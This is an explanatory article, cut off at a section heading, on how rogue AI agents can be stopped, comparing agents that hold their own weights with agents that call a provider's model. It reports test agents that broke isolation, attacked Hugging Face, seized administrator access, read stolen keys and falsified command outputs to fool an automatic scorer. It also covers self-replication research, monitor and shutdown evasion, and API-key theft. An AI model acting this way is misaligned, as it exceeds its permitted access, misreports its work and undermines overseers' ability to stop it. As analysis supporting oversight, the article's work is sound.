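# Who can shut down a rogue AI agent: agents with their own model weights compared with agents that call a provider's model

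## What does an AI agent need in order to keep running?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, for instance by running commands, editing files or buying services online. The model only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around it gives the model a description of the situation, reads the output and does what the output specifies. This cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops the program.

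Who can stop an AI agent depends a good deal on where its model runs. A weight-holding agent runs its own copy of a model on machines it has bought, rented or taken over. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. An API-dependent agent is a much smaller program that sends every request for a decision to a model on somebody else's computers, through an interface called an API (application programming interface). The company that runs that model and sells or grants access to it is the provider, and it can refuse the agent's requests. A weight-holding agent has no provider to refuse its requests, although other people, such as the owner of the machine, may still be able to shut it down.

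### The parts of a running agent

How to divide an AI agent into parts depends on the purpose. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, separates the model's weights from the scaffold, or harness, which is all the fixed code and text: the system prompt that opens every request, the code that routes the model's tool requests to a handler, and the code that extracts a final answer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe agents that broke into a server and set up a working model there. They list what the server must have before a copy can run: weights, an inference server, the harness and the prompt. Credentials and money also matter for the question of who can switch an agent off, because a person can control an agent through either one without touching its code.

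Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run it. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, and they cannot withdraw them afterward. Others keep the weights on their own servers, and copying them from there is called exfiltration.

Weights stored on a disk do nothing by themselves. Running a trained model to produce output, called inference, requires processors with enough memory to hold the weights, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and server software that loads the weights and answers requests. An agent that gets the weights onto a machine may still fail to start the server. When Air and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it got the weights onto the target machine in 27 runs but started a server in only 16 of them.

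The scaffold is the software that does the remaining work, and it also determines how much inference the agent uses. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven scaffolds on one software task. A 27-billion-parameter open-weight model finished the task with all seven, but it used 17,416 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with one scaffold and 2.4 million with another, nearly 140 times as many. This difference was measured with a single model on a single task. An agent short of money or hardware may be able to keep running with a scaffold that uses few tokens but not with one that uses many.

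An agent also needs memory. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's coding agent Codex resends the conversation so far with every request, so the scaffold keeps the history and the server need not remember earlier requests. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, a documentation page for the same agent, Codex keeps its state in one local folder, which commonly contains a settings file, a credentials file and a history file. Anyone who copies that folder has most of what distinguishes this agent from other programs that call the same model. However, they can't read some of the history, because OpenAI encrypts the records of the model's reasoning and the condensed versions of long conversations that it sends back (Bolin, 2026). A scaffold that switched to another company's model would presumably have to do without them.

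Credentials are the secrets that let an agent use resources it does not own. For an API-dependent agent, the most important is the API key, which ties each request to an account so the provider can bill the account or refuse the request. The key is a string of characters, so a thief can copy it and use it. In the test set-up of *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to make model servers run faster, the program that launches one of the scaffolds reads the key from the scaffold's folder and passes it on. Using someone else's paid or self-hosted model without permission is called LLMjacking. Agents may also carry logins for rented machines or the private keys to a cryptocurrency wallet.

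As for money, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write down the condition under which an agent pays its own way:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

"Cloud" means rented computing and storage, and "retries" means work wasted on failures. All the terms cover the same period, a day or a week. An agent with a human sponsor needs no revenue, since the sponsor covers the costs on the right-hand side. An agent on a hijacked machine or a stolen account needs less revenue, because the victim covers part of the bill. In every case, somebody is paying and may be able to stop.

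The two kinds of agent distribute these parts differently. Another party, the host, owns or rents out the machine on which a scaffold or a model runs.

| Part | API-dependent agent | Weight-holding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider | The agent, on a host's machine |
| Inference hardware | The provider | The host |
| Scaffold | The agent, on a host's machine | The agent, on a host's machine |
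| Memory and instructions | The agent, apart from items that only the provider can decrypt | The agent |
| Credentials | The agent has the key; the provider decides whether it works | None for the model; logins for any rented machines |
| Money | Whoever pays for the account and a modest machine | Whoever pays for a machine with GPUs, or the victim if the agent has taken it over |

### One step of the loop, traced twice

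In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders it may write to, the name of the current folder, and the user's request. It sends this prompt over the internet to OpenAI's address, with the credential in the message header. The server converts the text into tokens, runs the model and streams back the output. This first output is a tool call, an instruction to run the shell command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command on the user's machine, appends the contents of the file to the conversation, and sends everything to the server again. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. The scaffold then returns control to the user.

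Changing the address lets the scaffold use a model on the same machine. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample entry that points Codex at "localhost", a computer's name for itself, where a program called Ollama serves downloaded models. Unlike the neighbouring entry for an outside provider, the French company Mistral, this entry doesn't name an API key. The scaffold assembles its prompt as before but sends it to Ollama, which runs the model and returns a tool call. The scaffold then prints the README, appends the contents and sends everything back for the next round. No outside company sees the request, bills for it or can decline it.

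If both addresses run the same weights with the same settings, someone who watched only the commands could not tell which arrangement was in use, apart from the chance variation that models show anyway. In practice, Codex can use a web search that runs on OpenAI's servers, and it loses that tool without OpenAI. Bolin also notes that another company's server might put the prompt together in a different order. The larger obstacle is that developers of the strongest commercial models do not publish the weights, so changing the address usually means changing the model.

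The two kinds of agent can produce results that look alike from outside. Air and colleagues had both kinds try to break into a deliberately vulnerable web server and install a working model on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, each succeeded in a third of its attempts. Qwen3.6-27B, running on the researchers' own hardware, succeeded in 16 of 48, and GPT-5.4, which they could reach only through OpenAI's API, in 12 of 36. The harnesses differed, so these rates don't cleanly compare the models, but the owner of such a server would have had much the same problem either way. Qwen3.6-27B installed itself, while GPT-5.4, which had no access to its own weights, installed a different model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, from files the researchers had made available to it.

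### What copying involves

Self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, whether the copy includes the model weights or only the scaffold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on dangerous capabilities, uses a stricter definition, under which an agent must reproduce its model weights, application code and runtime environment without human supervision. An API-dependent agent cannot replicate by that definition. But it can copy its scaffold and key to a second machine, and anyone who wants to stop it then has two programs to deal with. The broader definition therefore fits the question of shutdown better.

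The two kinds of copy differ greatly in size. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte for each of its 122 billion parameters. Transferring them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes around 16 minutes. A scaffold is ordinary software with some text files attached. A 50-megabyte scaffold would transfer over the same connection in under half a second, and a minimal one can be far smaller.

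Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In a minority of the successful runs, the agent worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face, a public repository, and downloaded it from there instead of sending the weights itself. An agent built on an open-weight model can therefore also copy itself without sending its weights, as long as the download stays available.

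An API-dependent agent can multiply very quickly, but each new copy still needs the provider. An agent that holds its own weights multiplies slowly, and Air and colleagues describe the finished copies as having "no external dependencies". Each copy can run its model without a provider, but it still needs electricity, a machine that its owner leaves switched on and, to act beyond that machine, a network connection.

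### What "rogue" and "shut down" mean

A rogue agent is one that acts outside the authority of the people responsible for it, whatever its goals and whatever the cause, which need not be hostility. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes one test in which agents must keep the load balanced across model servers, and another in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services that the agents have deployed. Launching extra copies is an obvious way to keep a service up, but an agent that did so beyond what its operators had allowed would have gone rogue by trying to do its job. Air and colleagues make the more general point that an agent with a long task does better at it the longer it stays on and the more resources it controls.

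An agent's authority can also lapse because its operator loses interest or disappears. Qu and colleagues consider an agent that earns enough to pay its own running costs and carries on after this happens. Even if its activity was never forbidden, no one remains responsible for it.

There is little evidence on how often agents try to copy themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had not yet seen a model try this spontaneously, though models' scores for the ability to do it had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Disabling an agent's API key stops it whether it is malicious or confused, though a malicious agent may have prepared for this.

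People use "shut down" for three different results. The easiest to achieve is stopping one copy. Someone ends the process or turns off the machine, and that copy no longer acts. This is usually enough for an ordinary agent with a human sponsor, and Qu and colleagues call termination at that level, by killing the process or revoking the credentials, "trivial".

Stopping every copy of an agent is harder than stopping one, because someone must first find out where all the copies are or identify something they all need. According to Qu and colleagues, a population of agents persists when new copies come online faster than defenders take old ones down, even if defenders can stop any particular copy efficiently.

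Stopping an agent doesn't prevent someone from restarting it. Its history remains in its files, so anyone with a backup and a new API key can restart it roughly where it left off. If a provider cancels a key that a hundred copies share, all of them stop at once, but another copy can still start the next day on a different account. An open-weight model makes this harder to prevent. Even if defenders deleted every trace of one agent's memory and instructions, the model would still be publicly available, and somebody could build a very similar agent on it the same afternoon.

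### Counting who has to act

Reliability engineers use fault trees to work out how many things must go wrong before a system fails, and the same method works well for agents. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) starts from an event that engineers want to avoid, such as the failure of a main engine, and works backwards to its causes. A combination of basic events that can bring about the failure is called a cut set, and a cut set is minimal if every event in it is needed. For a rogue agent, failure is the outcome people want, and the basic events are decisions by people or companies to withdraw something the agent needs. A minimal cut set is then a group of parties that can together stop every copy of the agent, and in which every party is needed.

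An agent may rely on two parties, A and B, that each supply something. If it needs both, it stops when either withdraws, so there are two minimal cut sets, {A} and {B}, and each party can shut it down alone. If it can use either one, it stops only when both withdraw, so there is a single minimal cut set, {A, B}, and neither party can shut it down alone.

Vatn (2011), in *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*, defines a cut set as minimal if it cannot be reduced and still be a cut set, so the "smallest" cut sets need not have the fewest members. Suppose an agent needs A, and also needs either B or C. Its minimal cut sets are {A} and {B, C}, because neither would still be a cut set if it lost a member. Losing both A and B would also stop the agent, but {A, B} isn't minimal because losing A is enough.

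NASA's engineers look first for minimal cut sets with a single member, meaning one failure that is enough to stop the system. Someone who wants to stop an agent can look for the same single points of failure and contact whoever controls them. The handbook also warns that components that seem to back each other up can all fail from the same cause. For example, one manufacturing defect can jam several identical valves. Similarly, if one provider issued both of an agent's accounts, that provider can cancel both.

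A cut set lists who could stop every copy of the agent today, if they found out and chose to act. It goes out of date when the agent opens an account somewhere new or moves to another host. Preventing a restart would require the cooperation of everyone the agent could turn to next. That list is generally longer, and nobody has all of it.

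## Who can stop an agent that calls a provider's hosted model?

If an agent calls hosted models from only one provider, that provider can stop it by refusing its requests, without help from the agent's owner or anyone whose machines the agent uses. Depending on how the provider refuses, the refusal may affect only one request or everyone who uses the model.

### Six ways to refuse

| What the provider does | What it must know first | Who else it affects |
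|---|---|---|
| Refuses one request | That the request looks dangerous | People whose harmless requests look similar |
| Limits the rate | That an account is using the model unusually heavily | The account's legitimate heavy users |
| Revokes a key | Which key the agent uses | Every other program that uses the key |
| Closes an account | Which account is paying for the agent | All the customer's other projects |
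| Blocks a pattern of behaviour across accounts | What the agent's requests have in common | Any customer whose work fits the pattern |
| Withdraws the model | Which model the agent runs on | Everyone who uses the model |

A provider can stop an agent by revoking its key, but it must first identify that key among all those it has issued. If it cannot do so but knows which model the agent uses, it can still stop the agent by withdrawing that model, though this would also cut off a great many other people.

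When providers refuse a single request, they mostly do so automatically. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its method in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs for signs of danger. A classifier can block a request without identifying its sender. Anthropic can't make classifiers perfectly accurate, so it sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless.

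Staff at the model repository Hugging Face ran into this kind of blocking in July 2026 while investigating an attack on their company. They sent records of the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines.

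A refusal may also fail to stop the agent. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent may still get an answer, though from a less capable model.

Rate limits slow an agent down but don't stop it, and they have little effect on an agent that uses few tokens. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* compares seven scaffolds on a test task. If a provider limited an account to 100,000 tokens a minute, the scaffold that used the most tokens would need at least 24 minutes for the task, while the one that used the fewest could finish it five times a minute.

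Revoking a key stops every copy of the agent that depends on it and any legitimate program that shares it. If the agent uses a stolen key, the customer who owns the key loses service too. Closing the account also disables any other keys the agent has obtained from it, but a company with one misbehaving agent could lose every product it has built on the model.

OpenAI had a similar problem inside its own research network, where many jobs shared one credential for downloading software packages. After some agents misused the credential, OpenAI removed it from all new research jobs, according to its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

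A provider can block a pattern of behaviour even in agents whose accounts it has not identified. In June 2026 Anthropic learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Because the classifier detects the technique itself, Anthropic did not have to find out who else was using it. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

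### Why one decision can stop every copy

A provider can stop every copy of an agent that calls its hosted model without finding any of them, even if they run on a thousand machines in fifty countries, because each copy has to call the model for its next decision. If the copies share an API key, the provider can revoke it. If they use separate accounts, the provider can close every account or withdraw the model.

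Withdrawing a hosted model stops only the copies of an agent that have no other source of inference. Even an agent with a single provider may be able to switch to another of that provider's models.

Refusing requests also has no effect on what the agent has already done. If it has started a program that copies files every night, that program will keep running because it doesn't need a language model. Passwords the agent has stolen or published will remain valid until someone changes them. So the provider can stop the agent from making further decisions almost immediately, but other people may need days to clean up after it.

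### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access to transcripts and staff. They attribute about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models. The agents were rogue in the sense used here, since nobody had authorised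 the attack, but their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it and get a good score.

Every one of these agents needed OpenAI's servers to make its next decision, so OpenAI could stop them all, whichever of the two models they used. In some ways, stopping them was easier than it would usually be for a provider. OpenAI had launched the runs itself, so it didn't have to work out which customer was responsible, and it controlled the machines the agents were supposed to stay on. But the case was also harder than usual because, to measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that screen customers' requests.

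Hugging Face acted first, closing the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking the stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July. The lockout does not fully explain why the attack ended, because the attack was already fading by then. A large share of the runs had ended simultaneously around the start of 12 July, including those of all the identified main coordinators, and the investigators do not know why.

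It also did not end agents' unauthorised activity at OpenAI. Hugging Face could deny the agents a target, but it had no control over their inference and did not know whom to ask for help. In its 16 July disclosure, it wrote that it did not know whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one.

On 19 July agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI lists no events between the 13th and the 19th, and it attributes part of the activity on the 19th to a different internal model in a separate run, so this was not one continuous attack by the same agents. Agents using that model found a protected key and some code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed the key or the code, so a later agent could still have used them.

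The times in OpenAI's report make it possible to separate the delay in noticing from the speed of stopping. All are in UTC.

| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July, 16:07 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | 7 days 20 hours |
| The alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping active ExploitGym runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
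| Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July | OpenAI shuts down the last version of the research model that it found, 29 July | About 10 days |

OpenAI's summary of the incident dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its detailed list of events shows responders stopping runs on the evening of 19 July. OpenAI is the only source for the timings after 13 July, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine later events or the company's response.

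If anything, nearly eight days understates how long OpenAI took to notice. The alert on 19 July concerned activity on its own network, and nobody had yet connected it with Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials that had turned up in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

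OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call knew what the agents were doing, judged it acceptable, and advised the responders that they did not need to stop the run. That run was separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which started in July. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

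Once responders decided to stop the runs, they needed no one else's permission, and by 20 July OpenAI had blocked new launches of the test. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took full control of a machine and created an administrator account. One agent completed the challenge it had been set at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

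The clean-up took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Agents had also installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Such a program does little once agents stop sending it commands, but anyone else who can write to the place it checks can use it to get in, so Hugging Face also rebuilt its machines.

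### Withdrawing a model from everyone

OpenAI withdrew the research model in stages. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of this family of models and believed it had shut down all jobs using them. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the model and to others derived from it. It then found another version that was getting little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. A company that wants to withdraw a model has to know everywhere the model is running, and OpenAI missed a version even though only a small number of its staff used the model.

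Few people lost anything useful when the model that had driven most of the attack became unavailable. But investigators lost the chance to query it, because OpenAI had encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it.

In September 2026 OpenAI applied a broader restriction to its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company would pause other training, evaluation and inference in which these models use tools. On 20 September an agent in a training run had got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A model without tools can't run commands or browse the web, so this kind of restriction stops agents while leaving other uses possible. The press treated the measure mainly as a pause in training, and it is not clear that customers lost access to a model.

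A clearer case came three months earlier, though the provider did not act by choice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government placed both under export controls. According to the technology site Neowin, the order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and gave no details of the security concern. Moeed (2026), a developer, writes in a personal post, *Claude Fable 5 is currently unavailable, here's what actually happened*, that the Commerce Department issued the order and Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. Anthropic refers only to the US government.

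The order required Anthropic to keep both models only from foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for all users.

Anthropic says the order stemmed from the Amazon report about Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own tests that less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It had an interest in that result, though it says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also thought its safeguards were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

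The suspension did not involve a rogue agent, but it shows that a provider can withdraw a leading commercial model from every user very quickly. The order covered only two models, however, so an agent whose scaffold could switch to another model could have kept running.

### Automatic shutdown

After the July incident, OpenAI began changing its procedures so that runs would stop sooner. The new procedures rely partly on AI monitors that examine an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages someone at any hour who can end the experiment. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

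Under the new procedure, uncertainty among staff is a reason to pause a run. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

When OpenAI published its report in August, it was also developing a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. It was also building tools that would let responders halt evaluations throughout the company by type of job, type of agent or task. For example, a responder could stop every agent working on ExploitGym without first listing them. This is roughly equivalent, for internal tests, to blocking a pattern of behaviour among customers.

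The July timings suggest how much this might help. Pausing the runs within an hour of the alert on 19 July would have stopped them before agents stole a set of access tokens at 14:43 and before the break-ins that followed. OpenAI makes the larger claim that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made that estimate, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the estimate.

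Automatic termination would not have helped on 27 June, because the staff on call did respond but gave the wrong answer. The plan also concerns OpenAI's own training, evaluations and internal use. It does not commit the company to switching off a customer's agent when nobody responds. That would be a harder decision, because a false alarm could shut down someone's business instead of making OpenAI lose a test result.

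### If the provider is unaware, unwilling or compromised

A provider's powers are of little use if it doesn't know about the agent, doesn't want to stop it or has lost control of its own systems. The events of July 2026 are good evidence that a provider may not know. OpenAI was running the agents itself, and still failed for more than a week to notice that they had broken into another company. When a customer runs the scaffold, the provider sees only the requests and its own replies, and has to infer what else the agent is doing.

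A provider may have the power to stop an agent without anyone knowing to use it. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, but it couldn't tell whose model was responsible, and OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in the description. The companies made the connection four days later, when they compared credentials. Better monitoring would help, and so would a quick way for victims to reach the right provider.

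If a provider is unwilling to stop an agent, a government can sometimes make it do so. The provider may not want to lose revenue from a customer's agent or results from a test. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

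These powers are better suited to a model that poses a continuing risk than to an agent that someone needs to stop immediately. The Commission has to establish grounds for acting, and it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Even if the Commission had already been able to enforce the rules, they probably would not have covered most of the July agents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model that drove the attack.

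The best-known attempt to require a "kill switch" in the United States was California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly, but only the copies they controlled. Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but doesn't require a means of shutdown.

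The Fable 5 order nevertheless shows that the US government can use export controls to force a provider to withdraw a model, without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic complied the same day. Such an order takes effect much faster than the European procedure, but the government gave Anthropic little explanation, and the order harmed users who had done nothing wrong.

An order to stop an agent doesn't help if the provider can no longer carry it out. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's research environment and read passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI's responders still stopped the runs, and nothing in its report indicates that the agents tried to prevent this. The agents were trying to get a score on a test, and agents that wanted to keep running might have used the same access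 to prevent the shutdown.

A provider's records may also not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The cases they saw were small experiments meant to fool the automatic scorer, and the preparations remained visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with what Wijk and colleagues found, unless the monitors read different logs from the ones OpenAI gave the researchers.

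The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of their material because there was so much of it. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A provider takes the same risk when it monitors agents with the model they run on. The shared model is the kind of common cause that NASA's engineers warn about.

OpenAI's remedy is to prevent research jobs from changing their own network restrictions, and to use several independent controls so that an agent would have to defeat all of them at once. If agents managed to disable a provider's means of stopping them, the owner of the machines could still cut the power. If the provider rents its machines, the owner is a cloud company, which might also have to cut off many of the provider's other customers.

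## How far do stolen, resold and prepaid accounts weaken the provider's control?

A provider can still stop an agent that uses somebody else's account. But the agent's requests carry a real customer's credentials, so the provider must tell them apart from the customer's own requests to block the agent without cutting off the customer too.

Most of the evidence is about human criminals who steal or resell access to models for chatbots, coding or attacks on other companies. It gives a fair idea of how long such access lasts and what ends it, but it is a weaker guide to how well a rogue agent would get and keep that access. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, agents used credentials that outside organisations had left exposed, according to OpenAI. They did not need these credentials for inference, because OpenAI was supplying it.

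### The account's owner as a second party

The rightful owner of a stolen key can cancel it without asking the provider. If an agent relies on one stolen key, either the owner or the provider, acting alone, can stop every copy of it. If the agent had its own account, only the provider could do so.

This changes once the agent has several keys. Suppose it has two keys at provider P, belonging to customers A and B, and one at provider Q, belonging to customer C. Any one of the three is enough to keep it running. Its minimal cut sets are {P, Q}, {P, C}, {A, B, Q} and {A, B, C}, so nobody can stop it alone. The two providers could stop it together, and so could the three customers, but the customers don't know each other and have no way of knowing that the same thief took their keys.

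An account's owner knows what its programs should be doing and can recognise an unexpected charge. The provider can compare thousands of accounts, but it often can't tell what a particular customer would consider normal. The origin of the traffic may not reveal a theft either. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud account and ran a group of AI agents from inside it, so their traffic came from legitimate addresses. Theft can also mislead investigators afterwards, because the activity appears under the victim's name.

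### Who pays and who might notice

| Kind of access | Who bears the cost | Who might notice | What revocation costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | The key's owner, unless the provider forgives the bill | The owner, from the bill or a usage alert; the provider, if it finds the leaked key | The owner's own programs stop until they have a new key |
| Resold access | The agent pays the reseller a little; theft victims or companies that give free credit pay the rest | The reseller, which can read the requests; the provider, from similarities among accounts | One account out of a pool, or service for all the reseller's customers if the provider closes the whole pool |
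| Prepaid account | Whoever funds the agent, in advance | Mainly the provider | The agent's access to the unspent balance, with no innocent customer cut off |

A reseller typically runs a proxy, a server that relays requests between its customers and a pool of accounts. The accounts may be stolen, or someone may have opened them to collect free credit. *Free tokens for sale*, by threat researchers at the login software company Okta, describes a service that pools Amazon cloud accounts with $100 of starting credit each. The service charges 5–15% of the official price per token and accepts several cryptocurrencies. Its operators accidentally revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active.

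Resale hides the agent from the provider, which sees only the pooled accounts, but it also makes the agent depend on the reseller. If an agent has one reseller and no other source of inference, that reseller alone can stop it. Companies that carry the reseller's traffic may also be able to interrupt the agent. After Okta reported one such service to the network company Cloudflare, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site, but as of 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against a related address. Resellers sometimes supply a weaker model than the one they advertise, and an agent might not notice. More sophisticated resellers connect to several providers, so their customers can keep working when one account closes.

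When an agent or its backer opens a prepaid account, nobody will receive an unexpected bill and complain, so noticing the agent is largely up to the provider. One seller told Okta's researchers that a "created" account was better than a hacked one because a provider was more likely to shut down the hacked one. That seller had a history of defrauding customers, so the claim is poor evidence, but the reasoning seems right.

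Paying a reseller in cryptocurrency can conceal the payer, but a provider can close an account without knowing anyone's name. The name matters more for preventing a restart, because without it the provider may not recognise the same person opening another account. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would verify some new accounts with a government-issued identity document and a live selfie. To pass that check, an agent would need a willing person, a stolen identity or a good forgery. Such checks aren't secure against AI. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that criminals using AI agents tried to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks with real-time deepfakes.

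Free trials attract automated sign-up attempts on a large scale. Okta counted more than 105,000 at one AI video company, from just 251 internet addresses. The rate is uncertain because Okta's technical post gives the period as June 2023 to July 2026, while its article *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) gives it as one month of 2026.

### How long stolen access lasts

The most detailed timeline comes from an experiment described in *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the security company Permiso. Several of Permiso's clients had suffered thefts, but none had recorded the thieves' prompts. Amazon's logs leave out prompts and responses by default, according to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024), so an owner may know that somebody is using its account without knowing what for. In June 2024 Permiso set up a honeypot, an account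 that it wanted criminals to abuse so that it could watch them. It turned on logging of prompts and responses and left a working key in a public code repository.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Permiso exposes the key. Strangers try it within minutes, and Amazon detects the leak and notifies Permiso. |
| 1 August | Amazon places the key under a quarantine policy, which does not yet cover Bedrock, its service for calling hosted models. |
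| 5 August | One user's requests to the models increase dramatically. |
| 6 August | Amazon stops the account from launching further Bedrock resources. |
| 2 October | Amazon extends the quarantine policy to calls to Bedrock models. |

The account handled more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Nearly all were sexual role-play, apparently from the customers of a chatbot service, and a small share involved the sexual abuse of children. Permiso calculates that Amazon blocked the activity about 35 hours after it reached thousands of prompts and about 42 days after the first misuse.

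Amazon found the leak on the first of the 42 days, told its customer, Permiso, and left it to act, which Permiso chose not to do. In SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, an Amazon spokesperson complained that the researchers had deliberately disregarded security best practices. That's true, but a careless customer would have behaved in much the same way. Amazon's quarantine came 37 days after the notice and left the models open. Amazon blocked access to the models after a surge in use, and an agent making a few requests an hour might have gone on for longer.

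Even a well-informed owner can miss heavy use. METR (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that a thief had used one of its API keys for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. A model developer had given METR the credits free, so no bill revealed the theft. METR's staff were also used to running huge evaluations and seeing spurious rate-limit errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the thief was an outside attacker, not one of the AI agents METR tests.

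A much smaller customer noticed the misuse within hours. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a man whose Amazon bill, normally about $2 a month, rose to $730 in two or three hours. He had switched on cost alerts, which are off by default, and he closed the account almost at once. Because Amazon reported the costs with a delay, about half a day's use still came to between $10,000 and $20,000, which Amazon covered. A large customer whose usage is already high and irregular would be a better victim for an agent trying to stay unnoticed.

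Owners can limit the damage from a stolen key even if they don't notice the theft. Several providers let them cap spending on a key, and owners can restrict some keys to known internet addresses. According to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, some providers now also log affected users out and remove their payment cards automatically when the provider detects abuse.

These durations run from half a day to six weeks, but they aren't a representative sample. Journalists rarely report thefts that the owner stops in ten minutes, and they can't report thefts that nobody has discovered.

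### Pools of keys

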